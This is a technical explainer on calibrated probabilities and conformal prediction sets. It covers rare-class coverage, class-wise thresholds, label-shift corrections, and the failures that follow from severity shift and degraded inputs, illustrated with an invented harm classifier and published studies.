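$$(1-\alpha) - c_{\text{rare}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{common}}}{\pi_{\text{rare}}}\,\bigl[c_{\text{common}} - (1-\alpha)\bigr]$$

When overall coverage is fixed and the common class is nine times as large as the rare one, each percentage point of extra coverage in the common class lowers coverage in the rare class by nine points.

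Suppose there is no distribution shift, and one in ten items is harmful in both the calibration and deployment data. The correct Platt curve now has log odds of 2z − 4.2. Most items are benign, and the classifier is confident about most of those, so the true-label scores are generally low and the threshold falls to 0.346. The set includes "benign" when z is at most 1.78 and "harmful" only when z is at least 2.42.

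These sets cover 96.2% of benign items and 33.8% of harmful ones, or 90% of all items. The probabilities are perfectly calibrated and the coverage guarantee holds, even though about 41% of harmful items get the set {benign} and another 25% get an empty set.

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, found the same pattern in real data. Virtual screening uses a model to predict the properties of chemical compounds before anyone tests them in a laboratory, and the interesting compounds are usually rare. The study used four public data sets with two classes each. It trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on half of each data set, then used a quarter for calibration and a quarter for testing, with a 90% target. The splits were random, so the calibration and test compounds were exchangeable. The results are averages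 over ten splits:

| Data set | Rare class, share of compounds | Lowest coverage of rare class the guarantee allows | Measured, one threshold | Measured, class-wise thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE (enzyme inhibition) | 46% | 78% | 89.4% | 89.3% |
| BBBP (entry into the brain) | 23% | 57% | 64.8% | 90.3% |
| Tox21 (a toxicity test) | 16% | 38% | 38.9% | 89.4% |
| ClinTox (toxicity in clinical trials) | 8% | 0% | 4.2% | 94.6% |

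The third column is calculated from the identity above, not taken from the study. It assumes that the sets cover every compound in the common class, which leaves the rare class with coverage of 1 − α/π_rare. If the rare class makes up 10% of cases or less, a 90% guarantee allows the sets to miss all of it. Coverage on Tox21 was almost as low as the guarantee allows.

The identity needs the coverage of the common class, which depends on the model. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov therefore overstate their version of it when they say it predicts the size of the failure from quantities known before any model is trained. The class proportions alone give only the worst case, and coverage on BACE was well above its worst case.

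Other models also had low coverage of the rare class on BBBP, so the choice of model wasn't the cause. A neural network that reads molecular structure covered 63.3% of the class, and one pretrained on chemical formulas written as text covered 72.4%. A different nonconformity score, which adds up the probabilities of the labels from the most likely down to the true one, raised the random forest's coverage to 74.6%. The random forest was also fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.041.

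On BBBP, the random forest's sets had a single label for 95% of compounds. That label was right 89.7% of the time overall, but only 58.4% of the time for the rare class.

### A separate threshold for each class

Class-wise conformal prediction, also called Mondrian or label-conditional, computes one threshold per class. The threshold for "harmful" is the score at rank ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉ among the m harmful calibration examples, and the threshold for "benign" comes from the benign examples in the same way. For a new item, the procedure compares each label's score with that label's threshold, so it doesn't need to know the true class.

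The rank argument then applies within each class. If the new item is harmful, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the harmful scores, so the sets cover at least 1 − α of harmful items. This only requires the new item to be exchangeable with the harmful calibration examples.

In the harm classifier with 10% harmful items, class-wise thresholds move the cut-offs back to 0.718 and 1.282. Coverage is 90% in both classes, and the average set grows from 0.95 labels to 1.14. In the virtual-screening study, the average set grew from 1.05 to 1.26 labels on BBBP, from 1.12 to 1.49 on Tox21, and from 0.99 to 1.75 on ClinTox. Most ClinTox compounds therefore got both labels, which gives a chemist very little information.

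Class-wise thresholds also require at least nine calibration examples of each class for a 90% target, and at least 99 for a 99% target. With fewer, the threshold for that class is infinite and its label appears in every set. Coverage also varies more when a class has few calibration examples. ClinTox had about 28 rare-class compounds in each calibration set. With exactly 28 and a 90% target, the threshold is the 27th-smallest score, which gives an expected coverage of 27/29, or 93.1%, with a standard deviation of nearly 5 points. The study attributes the overshoot to 94.6% to the small number of rare-class test compounds, but rounding up the rank probably explains much of it.

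If 1% of messages are harmful, a team would need to label about 100,000 randomly sampled messages to get 1,000 harmful ones. The team could search for harmful examples instead, but those would have to resemble the harmful messages that arrive in deployment.

Each class's threshold can have its own coverage target. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, points out that some errors are worse than others. For example, losing a real email to the spam folder usually does more harm than letting some spam through. He also notes that class-wise thresholds let the user control the counterparts of the false positive and false negative rates. With a 99% target for harmful items and 90% for benign ones, the harm classifier would include "harmful" whenever z is at least −0.33, and 53% of benign items would get both labels.

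Controlling these rates does not control how often a particular prediction set contains the true label. When one in ten items is harmful and both coverage targets are 90%, 76.4% of harmful items and 10% of benign items get the set {harmful}. Since benign items are nine times as common, 54% of the items that get {harmful} are benign.

### Thresholds for other groups

The same method works for any groups chosen before calibration, including groups based on the input. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests it on predictions of whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Hospitals differ in which measurements they record, and a model may make different errors for patients whose records lack a particular measurement. The paper selects the measurement whose availability varied most between hospitals and sets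 separate thresholds for patients with and without it.

The data were 106,488 records from 82 American hospitals and 58,879 patients from six care units of another hospital. The test sites were different from the calibration sites, so the formal guarantee didn't apply. Across three types of model and both sources of data, separate thresholds always reduced the average gap between the target and the coverage of the worse-covered group, by a median of 1.9 percentage points.

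Within individual hospitals, the gain from using separate thresholds instead of one fell from 1.9 points to about 0.5 for logistic regression, and from 1.2 points to almost nothing for a small neural network. For XGBoost, separate thresholds did slightly worse than a single one, although the difference was within the range of chance. Much of the gain had come from pooling hospitals, because too much coverage in one can cancel out too little in another.

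Separate thresholds for the measurement groups also did not make the sets cover the rarer outcome reliably. For XGBoost on the 82-hospital data, overall coverage was 89.5%, but the sets included "death" for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Because fewer than 11% of patients died, overall coverage could stay near 90% even though the sets missed most deaths. Separate thresholds for each combination of predicted risk and outcome raised the coverage of deaths to 90.8%, but the sets then contained both labels for 63.7% of patients.

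You and colleagues also multiplied XGBoost's predicted odds of death by 4 or by 1/4, which did not change how it ranked patients, and refitted the conformal thresholds. Overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%, but coverage among patients who died was 59.3% with the higher odds and 2.4% with the lower ones. Temperature scaling left every set unchanged.

With two labels, the nonconformity score of a positive case falls as its logit rises, and the score of a negative case rises with it. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number preserves the order of the scores, so the sets stay the same. Adding a positive constant to the logits lowers the scores of positive cases and raises those of negative cases, which can change their order. Platt scaling with a positive slope a and an intercept b therefore affects pooled conformal sets only through the ratio b/a, which fixes the raw score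 at which the probability is 0.5. Changing only b, or only a when b isn't zero, can change the sets. Class-wise sets depend only on the order of scores within each class, so neither a nor b affects them as long as a is positive.

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov argue that rescaling the probabilities cannot fix the coverage of a rare class. With two classes, this is true of temperature scaling, but changing the intercept can fix it. Class-wise thresholds guarantee coverage for each class, which changing the intercept does not.

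### Why no method can cover every individual case

A patient or a moderator might want a stronger guarantee, that the set has a 90% chance of containing the true label for their particular input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right 95% of the time on average but never for patients under 25.

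The harm classifier does not meet this stronger standard even when both classes have 90% coverage. With equal numbers of benign and harmful items, an item with z = −1 gets the set {benign}, which is right 98% of the time. An item with z just under 0.718 gets the same set, but it is right only 64% of the time. Items with z between 0.718 and 1.282 get both labels, so their sets are always right.

Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the data. The result applies when each exact input has zero probability, as with a continuous score. A method with this guarantee must include each label with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input. With two labels and a 90% target, its sets must contain at least 1.8 labels on average, compared with 1.14 for the harm classifier's ordinary sets.

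The proof that Angelopoulos and colleagues give is short:

1. Choose any input x and any label y, however implausible the pair.
2. Alter the true distribution slightly so that, with a tiny probability ε, a case is exactly the pair (x, y). Under the altered distribution, the input x always has the label y.
3. The method must work for every distribution, including this one, so its set for x must contain y with a probability of at least 1 − α.
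4. With n calibration examples, the altered pair appears in the data with a probability of at most nε. If ε is small enough, the data will almost certainly look the same as data from the original distribution.
5. The method can't tell the two situations apart, so it must include y with a probability of at least 1 − α under the original distribution too.

A method that ignores the data and returns every label with probability 1 − α, and an empty set otherwise, also meets the individual guarantee. The proof shows that no method with this guarantee can be more informative than this one at an input that has zero probability.

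Barber and colleagues considered a weaker goal, such as 90% coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. Sets that miss only 1% of all cases meet this goal, because they can't miss more than 10% of any such subgroup. But for the harm classifier, 99% marginal coverage means giving both labels to 62% of items. For predictions of a numerical outcome, Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this approach.

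These results rule out a guarantee for every input, or for every large subgroup, when nothing is known about the distribution. Guarantees are still possible for a limited number of groups chosen in advance, which is why class-wise thresholds work. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists other partial solutions, including guarantees that hold on average under weights the user chooses.

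With additional assumptions, a method can also approach 90% coverage for each input as the data grow. *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) divides the remaining error into three parts: error in estimating the score, the limited number of calibration cases, and the difference between the threshold the method uses and the one a particular input needs. More data reduce the first two. The third remains if the method uses one threshold for inputs that need different ones, as with the harm classifier at z = −1 and z = 0.7.

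## What breaks when the class proportions change?

Label shift changes only the class proportions, so we can calculate exactly how far off a calibrated probability becomes. For conformal sets, the effect on coverage depends on whether they covered every class equally well before the shift.

### How the true probability moves

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item with score z is harmful are the ratio of the two classes' score densities at z times the odds of the harmful class. Let π be the share of harmful items in the calibration data and π′ the share in deployment. Label shift leaves both densities unchanged, so their ratio cancels when we divide the new odds by the old ones. If p is the correct probability under the old proportions and p′ the correct one under the new, then

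$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a team calibrates the invented harm classifier on data that are 50% harmful and then uses it on traffic that is 1% harmful. Because the calibration data were balanced, a stated probability of 0.90 means that a harmful item is nine times as likely as a benign one to get that score. But the traffic has 99 benign items for every harmful one, so the odds that an item with this score is harmful fall from 9 to 9/99, and its true probability of being harmful is about 0.083.

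After the shift, every stated probability is too high. An item with a stated probability of 0.99 has only a 50% chance of being harmful. The average stated probability is 0.23 and the true share of harmful items is 0.01, so the expected calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.22.

With more than two classes, the correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results to sum to one. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive this formula and describe it as well known.

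The correction multiplies all the odds by the same number, so the ranking of the items doesn't change and the AUROC stays at 92%. But harmful items are so rare that most flagged items can still be benign. Of 10,000 items, 100 are harmful, and a threshold at z = 1 flags 84 of them along with about 1,570 benign ones, so only 5% of the flagged items are harmful, compared with 84% in the calibration data. To flag only items that are more likely harmful than not, the team would have to raise the threshold to about z = 3.3, which would catch only 10% of the harmful items.

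### Why a new intercept repairs Platt scaling

On the log-odds scale, multiplying by a constant becomes adding one:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = az + b + \ln\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

The slope doesn't depend on the class proportions, so only the intercept has to change. In the example, changing the intercept from −2 to −6.6 makes the Platt curve exact again.

The derivation needs only the ratio of the two densities to stay the same at every score, so the densities themselves may change. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) calls this wider case "invariant density ratio" shift. It could happen if, for example, unclear messages became more common in both classes at the same rate.

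The correction assumes that the old probabilities were right. If the team had skipped Platt scaling and read z as a logit, an item with z = 3 would get a corrected probability of 0.17, when the true figure is 0.36. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) argues that correcting the intercept alone is not enough for classifiers in general, because their probabilities are miscalibrated even without label shift.

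Small errors in the old probabilities can also become large ones. When the harmful share falls from 50% to 1%, a stated 0.99 becomes 0.50 and a stated 0.995 becomes 0.67, so a calibration error of half a percentage point grows to 17 points. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, prove that for probabilities that come from binning, the old error can grow by a factor of up to 2κ, where κ is the largest ratio of new to old class share divided by the smallest. Here the ratios are 1.98 for benign items and 0.02 for harmful ones, so κ is 99. This is a worst case, but it applies to the highest scores, which a moderator is most likely to act on.

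### Undersampling as a deliberate label shift

A modeller who deletes most of the common class before training deliberately causes a label shift. The labels of the full data set are still available, so the modeller can either apply the odds correction or fit a Platt curve to the full data. Phelps and colleagues compared these options on simulated data where the true probability of every case was known.

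The comparison used four hypothetical classifiers, each assumed to be trained on roughly balanced data. One was perfect for those data, one pushed its probabilities towards 0.5, one pushed them towards 0 and 1, and one was perfect except for random noise. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error after each repair, in percentage points, on data with about 2.1% positive cases. The calibration set had a million cases.

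| Classifier | Odds correction alone | Platt scaling on probabilities | Platt scaling on logits | Flexible curve on logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Pushes towards 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Pushes towards 0 and 1 | 5.69 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Perfect plus noise | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The odds correction is exact for the perfect classifier, but its typical error for the overconfident one is more than twice the average probability. Platt scaling on probabilities does best when the classifier pushes probabilities towards 0.5, because Phelps and colleagues gave that classifier exactly the kind of error that a logistic curve in the probability removes. The flexible curve, which replaces Platt's straight line in the log odds with a smooth curve, is the safest choice in this table, but with only 100,000 calibration cases and 0.2% positives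 it was often worse than ordinary Platt scaling on logits.

Ordinary Platt scaling on probabilities corrects the classifier that pushes predictions towards 0.5 but distorts the perfect one, so someone choosing between these four classifiers after scaling would pick the corrected classifier over the perfect one.

A test on real data, 38,500 forest cover records of which 7% were positive, gave a similar ordering. The neural network trained on all the positives in its share of the data but only a tenth of the negatives. Total log loss on the test cases was 523 with Platt scaling on probabilities, 500 with the odds correction and 493 with Platt scaling on logits.

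### When conformal coverage survives

Under label shift, the nonconformity scores within each class keep their distribution. If the threshold stays the same, so does the coverage of each class. Only the weights in the average change. Suppose a conformal method covers 92% of benign items and 52% of harmful ones:

| Share of harmful items | Marginal coverage |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91.6% |
| 5% | 90% |
| 20% | 84% |
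| 50% | 72% |

If 5% of the calibration data were harmful, split conformal prediction met its 90% coverage target at that proportion. Coverage will rise above 90% if harmful items become rarer and fall below it if they become more common. In the worst case, where every item is harmful, marginal coverage falls to 52%, the coverage for the harmful class.

The harm classifier was calibrated on data that was 50% harmful, and its prediction sets cover 90% of each class, so marginal coverage is 90% for any class proportions. But when only 1% of items are harmful, a stated probability of 0.90 corresponds to an actual probability of 0.083. The sets also become less useful, because about 93% of the items with the set {harmful} are benign.

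If the team had instead calibrated on data in which 10% of items were harmful, the prediction sets would have covered only 33.8% of harmful items. If the harmful share then rose to 50%, marginal coverage would fall from 90% to 65%.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) observed this kind of failure in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*. They used CAMELYON17, a collection of microscope slides from five clinics on which experts had marked the tumours. They trained five neural networks to tell tumour from normal tissue in small patches of the slides from three of the clinics. The networks were right 97.6% of the time on new patches from the same clinics. With 1,000 calibration patches, the conformal sets met their coverage targets.

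Mehrtens and colleagues then resampled the same test patches to change the proportion of tumours, and coverage fell below the target. The individual images were unchanged, so the new proportions must have caused the drop. The team plots the shortfall but doesn't state its size or the new proportions, so the experiment is better evidence that coverage fails than of how badly it fails.

Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that coverage should suffer little if the classes are almost perfectly separable, because nearly every prediction set then contains the right label, regardless of class. The CAMELYON17 networks came fairly close to separating the classes that well. Mehrtens and colleagues plotted coverage only for targets at or above the networks' accuracy, where even a small difference between the classes can matter.

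The same study found a more worrying result on HAM10K, a collection of skin images showing seven conditions, on which the networks were right 78% of the time. Overall coverage was on target, but the prediction sets covered ordinary moles too often and every other condition, including melanoma, too rarely. A clinic that sees mostly suspicious lesions would therefore get lower coverage than the study measured.

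### Estimating the new proportions without labels

All the corrections so far need the new class proportions. A hospital may know them from its records, but a moderation team often has only a stream of unlabelled messages. Under label shift, the team can estimate the proportions from the classifier's own outputs.

One method uses the classifier's known error rates. Let t be the share of harmful items it flags, f the share of benign items it flags, and r the share of all deployment items it flags. Label shift keeps t and f the same, so r = π′t + (1 − π′)f, which gives

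$$\pi' = \frac{r - f}{t - f}$$

With a threshold at z = 1, the harm classifier flags 84.1% of harmful items and 15.9% of benign ones. If it flags 16.55% of deployment items, the estimated harmful share is 1%.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this method to any number of classes and prove that its estimate approaches the true value as the data grow. The method works even if the classifier is inaccurate or uncalibrated, as long as its outputs distinguish every class from the others. Their example is a pneumonia classifier, trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease, that flags 5% of patients in January. It used to flag only about 0.1%, so false alarms can't account for much of the rise. If it catches 80% of cases, about 6% of patients have pneumonia.

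The estimate can be poor when the class is rare. Suppose the team measured the harm classifier's error rates on 1,000 benign and 1,000 harmful calibration items and has 10,000 unlabelled deployment items. The standard error is then about 1.8 percentage points, so if the true share is 1%, more than a quarter of the estimates will be negative. Most of the error comes from the uncertainty in f, so more unlabelled data won't help much. Raising the threshold to flag only items with z of at least 3 cuts the standard error to about 0.8 points. Lipton and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero. They also advise building calibration data with equal class sizes when nobody knows what proportions to expect.

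Saerens and colleagues proposed a second method, which uses the probabilities instead of the flags:

1. Start with the old class proportions.
2. Correct every deployment item's probability for the current estimate of the proportions.
3. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

This works because calibrated probabilities average to the true share of the class. For the harm classifier on traffic that is 1% harmful, the estimate goes from 0.50 to 0.23, 0.12 and 0.07, and keeps falling towards 0.01. The procedure is a case of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, a standard way of fitting models with missing data, which here are the labels.

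Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with two classes. They trained a neural network on 500 examples of each class and tested it on sets of 1,000 with different proportions, averaging the results over ten runs:

| True share | EM estimate | Estimate from error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 80% | 77.3% | 73.9% |
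| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

Both methods were biased towards 50%, though EM was less biased. Part of the bias in the last column may come from measuring the error rates on the training examples, on which a network usually makes fewer mistakes than on new cases. Lipton and colleagues avoid this by measuring the error rates on held-out data.

Even biased estimates of the class proportions improved the classifier's decisions. When the true share was 10%, the EM correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, while correcting with the true proportions would have given 94.0%. On three medical data sets with a true share of 20%, EM estimated 24.8%, 18.0% and 24.6%. Accuracy rose by 8.9 points for diabetes and 7.7 for liver disorders, but by only 0.7 for breast cancer, where the network was already right 91% of the time. When the proportions had not changed, the correction lowered accuracy slightly,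 from 87.0% to 86.9% on the artificial data. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend a statistical test for a change in proportions before applying the correction.

EM needs probabilities that are reasonably calibrated for the old data. When the network had only 50 training examples per class instead of 500, its probabilities were worse, and EM's estimate of a true 20% share rose from 22.0% to 24.9%. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) calibrates the classifier on held-out data before running EM. Podkopaev and Ramdas call the theory somewhat circular, because the guarantees for this kind of estimate require a calibrated classifier, and calibration is hard to guarantee.

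Estimates of the new proportions have other uses. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the ratio of new to old class shares can be used to correct the probabilities or to weight the old examples when retraining the classifier. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) estimates the calibration error in deployment from labelled old data and unlabelled new data.

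All of this depends on label shift being the cause. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) points out that without some assumption linking old and new data, the problem has no unique answer. If the harm classifier flags more items because benign users have adopted new slang, both methods will report more harmful items. Lipton and colleagues suggest checking for label shift by weighting the old labelled inputs to match the estimated proportions and testing whether they resemble the new inputs. A mismatch is evidence against label shift.

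### Repairing the sets

Podkopaev and Ramdas adapt split conformal prediction to label shift by weighting the calibration scores:

1. For each label, divide its new share by its old share to get a weight.
2. Give every calibration score the weight of its true label.
3. For each label the set might include, add one more score at the highest possible value, with that label's weight. This plays the same role as the "+ 1" in the ordinary method.
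4. The threshold for that label is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α of the total.

If the weights are exactly right, the sets have at least 1 − α marginal coverage for any sample size. If the weights are estimated, the proof guarantees this coverage only in the limit of unlimited data.

In a simulation with three classes, Podkopaev and Ramdas changed the class shares from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. Over 1,000 repetitions, ordinary conformal sets typically missed the target coverage, while weighted sets reached it, whether the weights were the true ones or were estimated with Lipton and colleagues' method. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested a small neural network that classified wine by quality, with the class shares changing from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Coverage came close to the target with the true weights and was slightly worse with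 the estimated ones. They attribute the shortfall to the imperfect classifier and errors in the estimated weights.

Class-wise thresholds need no weights. They cover each class at the target rate, so overall coverage stays at that rate whatever the class proportions, and the guarantee holds for finite samples.

The harm classifier shows how the repairs differ. Suppose the team calibrates at 10% harmful and deploys at 50%, with a target of 90% and enough data to ignore sampling error:

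| Method | Coverage, benign | Coverage, harmful | Marginal coverage | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 96.2% | 33.8% | 65% | 0.86 |
| Weighted scores | 99.9% | 80.1% | 90% | 1.39 |
| Corrected probabilities and weighted scores | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.14 |
| Class-wise thresholds | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.14 |

Weighting restores average coverage but still covers harmful items less often than benign ones. It also produces larger sets than class-wise thresholds, because the scores still come from probabilities that are too low for the new proportions. Correcting the probabilities before computing the scores removes both problems here, but it equalises coverage between the classes only because the two bell curves have the same width.

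Correcting the probabilities without refitting the threshold can reduce coverage of the rare class. If the team calibrates on data that is 50% harmful, corrects the probabilities for traffic that is 1% harmful and keeps the old threshold of 0.637, coverage of harmful items falls from 90% to 15%. Marginal coverage rises to 99%, so someone checking only the overall figure would think that the sets had improved.

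Class-wise thresholds need the whole distribution of scores within each class to stay the same. Under the wider "invariant density ratio" shift, the odds correction still gives the right probabilities, but class-wise coverage can change.

### Combining old labels with a few new ones

*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, by Sun, Song and Hero, gives a two-stage method for a classifier that was badly calibrated even before the shift, when there are many old labelled examples but few new ones. The first stage fits a calibration map to the old data. The second uses the new labels only to estimate the new class proportions, then applies the odds correction.

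In their simulation, the share of positive cases falls from 50% to 10%, and the classifier is underconfident. There are 1,000 old labels and 100 new ones. The calibration map sorts cases into bins by score and replaces each score with the frequency of positives in its bin. The table gives the mean squared gap between the final probability and the true frequency at each score. It splits the gap into miscalibration and the loss from giving different scores the same probability:

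| Method | Miscalibration | Loss from merging scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate on old data only | 0.016 | 0.0032 | 0.019 |
| Recalibrate on new data only | 0.0020 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| Odds correction only | 0.026 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Both stages | 0.00019 | 0.0032 | 0.0034 |

Recalibrating on the new data alone does worst overall. A hundred labels are enough for only a few bins, so cases with very different risks get the same probability. The two-stage method avoids this by taking the shape of the curve from the old data and using the new labels to estimate only one number. It assumes label shift, so if the shape of the curve has changed too, the second stage can't correct it.

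### A target proportion does not determine the probabilities

Sometimes the new proportion is known but the kind of shift isn't. A bank may expect 5% of its current borrowers to default, although only 1% of those in its historical data did. It needs to adjust each borrower's probability of default so that the average is 5%. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, points out that many different adjustments give the same average.

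After the share of harmful cases falls to 1%, the harm classifier's stated probabilities average 0.23. The odds correction and multiplying every probability by 0.043 both bring the average down to 0.01, but the first turns a stated 0.90 into 0.083 and the second turns it into 0.039. Matching the average therefore doesn't show which correction is right. The odds correction is right if the distribution of cases within each class has not changed. Otherwise, a different adjustment is needed.

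Tasche compares eight methods on an invented credit portfolio in which borrowers have scores from 0 to 16, and higher scores mean more risk. The average score was about 6.4 in the old data and is 4.8 in the new data, even though the default rate is supposed to have risen from 1% to 5%. Under label shift, more defaulters would have raised the average score, so no mixture of the old classes could have produced the new scores. Four of the methods show the range of answers:

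| Method | Average probability | Implied AUROC | Average square root of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all probabilities, with a cap at 1 | 5.0% | 0.950 | 0.132 |
| Odds correction | 6.0% | 0.930 | 0.160 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities, chosen to keep the old AUROC | 5.0% | 0.802 | 0.179 |
| Platt scaling on logits, chosen to keep the old AUROC | 5.0% | 0.803 | 0.192 |

The odds correction misses the 5% target because its assumption is false here. A team can check for this kind of failure by comparing the average corrected probability with the known class proportion. If they differ, either the shift is not pure label shift or the old probabilities were wrong. The implied AUROC is the ranking ability the classifier would have if the adjusted probabilities were correct. The old AUROC was 0.802, so the first two methods assume that the classifier has become much better at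 ranking borrowers.

The last column stands in for bank capital rules, under which required capital typically rises steeply at low probabilities and flattens out at higher ones. The methods that keep the old AUROC give higher figures, so they would make the bank hold more capital, which is why Tasche prefers them. But they assume that the new borrowers are as easy to rank as the old ones, which nobody can verify until some new borrowers have defaulted.

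## What breaks when cases become milder, harder or more degraded?

The odds correction and class-wise thresholds both work under label shift because the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. If harassment becomes subtler or a camera lens gets dirty, those distributions change and neither method is reliable. Probabilities can be too high at some scores and too low at others, and coverage can fall far below the 90% target in one class while another class still meets it.

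### Moving one of the bell curves

Suppose that the mean of the harmful scores in the invented harm classifier moves from 2 to μ, while the benign scores stay the same, and that a share π of the items are harmful. Bayes' rule gives the correct log odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu z - \frac{\mu^2}{2} + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Label shift changes only the last term, so a new intercept corrects for it. Severity shift changes μ, and therefore the slope as well. The Platt curve stays at 2z − 2 because the team fitted it when μ was 2 and half the items were harmful. The first row of the table gives this curve's probabilities, and the other rows give the true ones. Half the items are harmful unless noted, and the coverage figures are for class-wise thresholds with a 90% target.

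| Deployment data | Correct log odds | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 2 | Coverage of harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the calibration data | 2z − 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 90% |
| Milder harm (mean 1) | z − 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 61% |
| More severe harm (mean 3) | 3z − 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 99% |
| Milder harm, 18% of items harmful | z − 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 61% |
| More noise in both classes (variance 2) | z − 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 82% |

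When harmful cases become milder, their scores move closer to the benign ones, so any score is weaker evidence either way. An item at z = 0 still gets a stated probability of 0.12, but its true probability is 0.38. The stated probabilities are too low for z below 1.5 and too high above it, and the expected calibration error rises from 0 to about 0.16.

When harmful items become more severe, the classifier ranks items better, with AUROC rising from 92% to 98%, but its probabilities become less accurate. An item at z = 1 gets a predicted probability of 0.50, but the true probability is 0.18 because few harmful items now score that low. The ECE is about 0.08.

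With class-wise thresholds, the prediction set includes "harmful" when z is at least 0.718, so coverage of harmful items is Φ(μ − 0.718), where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. When μ falls from 2 to 1, coverage falls from 90% to 61%, and the other 39% of harmful items get the set {benign}. Collecting more calibration data from the old period would not help, because those items have the old mean.

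When μ rises to 3, coverage rises to 99%. This error is safer, but 24% of benign items still have "harmful" in their set. Raising the cut-off to 1.718 would reduce that share to 4% and still cover 90% of harmful items.

### When two shifts partly cancel

Suppose harm becomes both milder and rarer, with the harmful share falling from 50% to 18%. The correct log odds are then z − 2. The fall in prevalence cancels the error in the intercept but not the error in the slope. At z = 0 the stated probability of 0.12 is correct, so a spot check of low-scoring items would find nothing wrong, but at z = 2 the stated probability is 0.88 and the true one is 0.50.

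Methods for estimating new class proportions can also go wrong here. If harm becomes milder while half the items are still harmful, the share of items that the classifier flags at z = 1 falls from 50% to 33%. The formula based on the classifier's old error rates then estimates that 25% of items are harmful. Correcting the odds for a 25% harmful share lowers the stated probability at z = 0 from 0.12 to 0.04, further from the true value of 0.38.

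Noise is easier to correct than milder harm. Suppose garbled transcripts add random error with variance 1 to the scores of both classes. Harmful and benign are still equally likely at z = 1, and the correct log odds are half the stated ones at every score. A temperature of 2 would correct the probabilities exactly, although the team would need new data to find it. Milder harm also halves the slope of the log odds, but it moves the point where the classes are equally likely from z = 1 to z = 0.5, so no single temperature can correct the probabilities.

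Average coverage for a class can hide weak coverage of its mild-looking cases, even before any shift. You and colleagues report this for predictions of death in intensive care. With a separate threshold for each outcome, the prediction sets covered none of the deaths among the third of patients with the lowest predicted risk in the 82-hospital data, and 1.5% of them in the other data set. If a larger share of a hospital's deaths came from patients who had looked safe, coverage of deaths would fall even if the death rate stayed the same.

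### Calibration under cloud, noise and blur

Temperature scaling works on data like the calibration data but often fails under even moderate shift, according to the summary in *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) of results from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019). Recent studies of degraded inputs usually cite the 2019 paper.

Lehmann and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind on satellite and aerial images. They froze the weights of 16 image networks and trained a linear classifier on the output of each, for four data sets. They fitted a temperature on 400 clean images per data set. Then they degraded the test images in five grades with synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. The lightest cloud grade covered about 20% of the pixels and the heaviest covered all of them. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 16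 networks.

| Degradation | Clean | Grade 3 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

Confidence fell much more slowly than accuracy. The average ECE was about 0.04 on clean images, but under the heaviest cloud it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across the networks. Almost every network became overconfident, as the harm classifier does when its scores get noisier.

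Heavy cloud can hide the ground completely, so nobody should expect high accuracy at grade 5. A calibrated classifier would still be useful there, because its confidence would drop along with its accuracy. But these networks remained confident, and setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions barely improved accuracy at the higher grades. A human reviewer checking only the low-confidence images would miss most of the errors.

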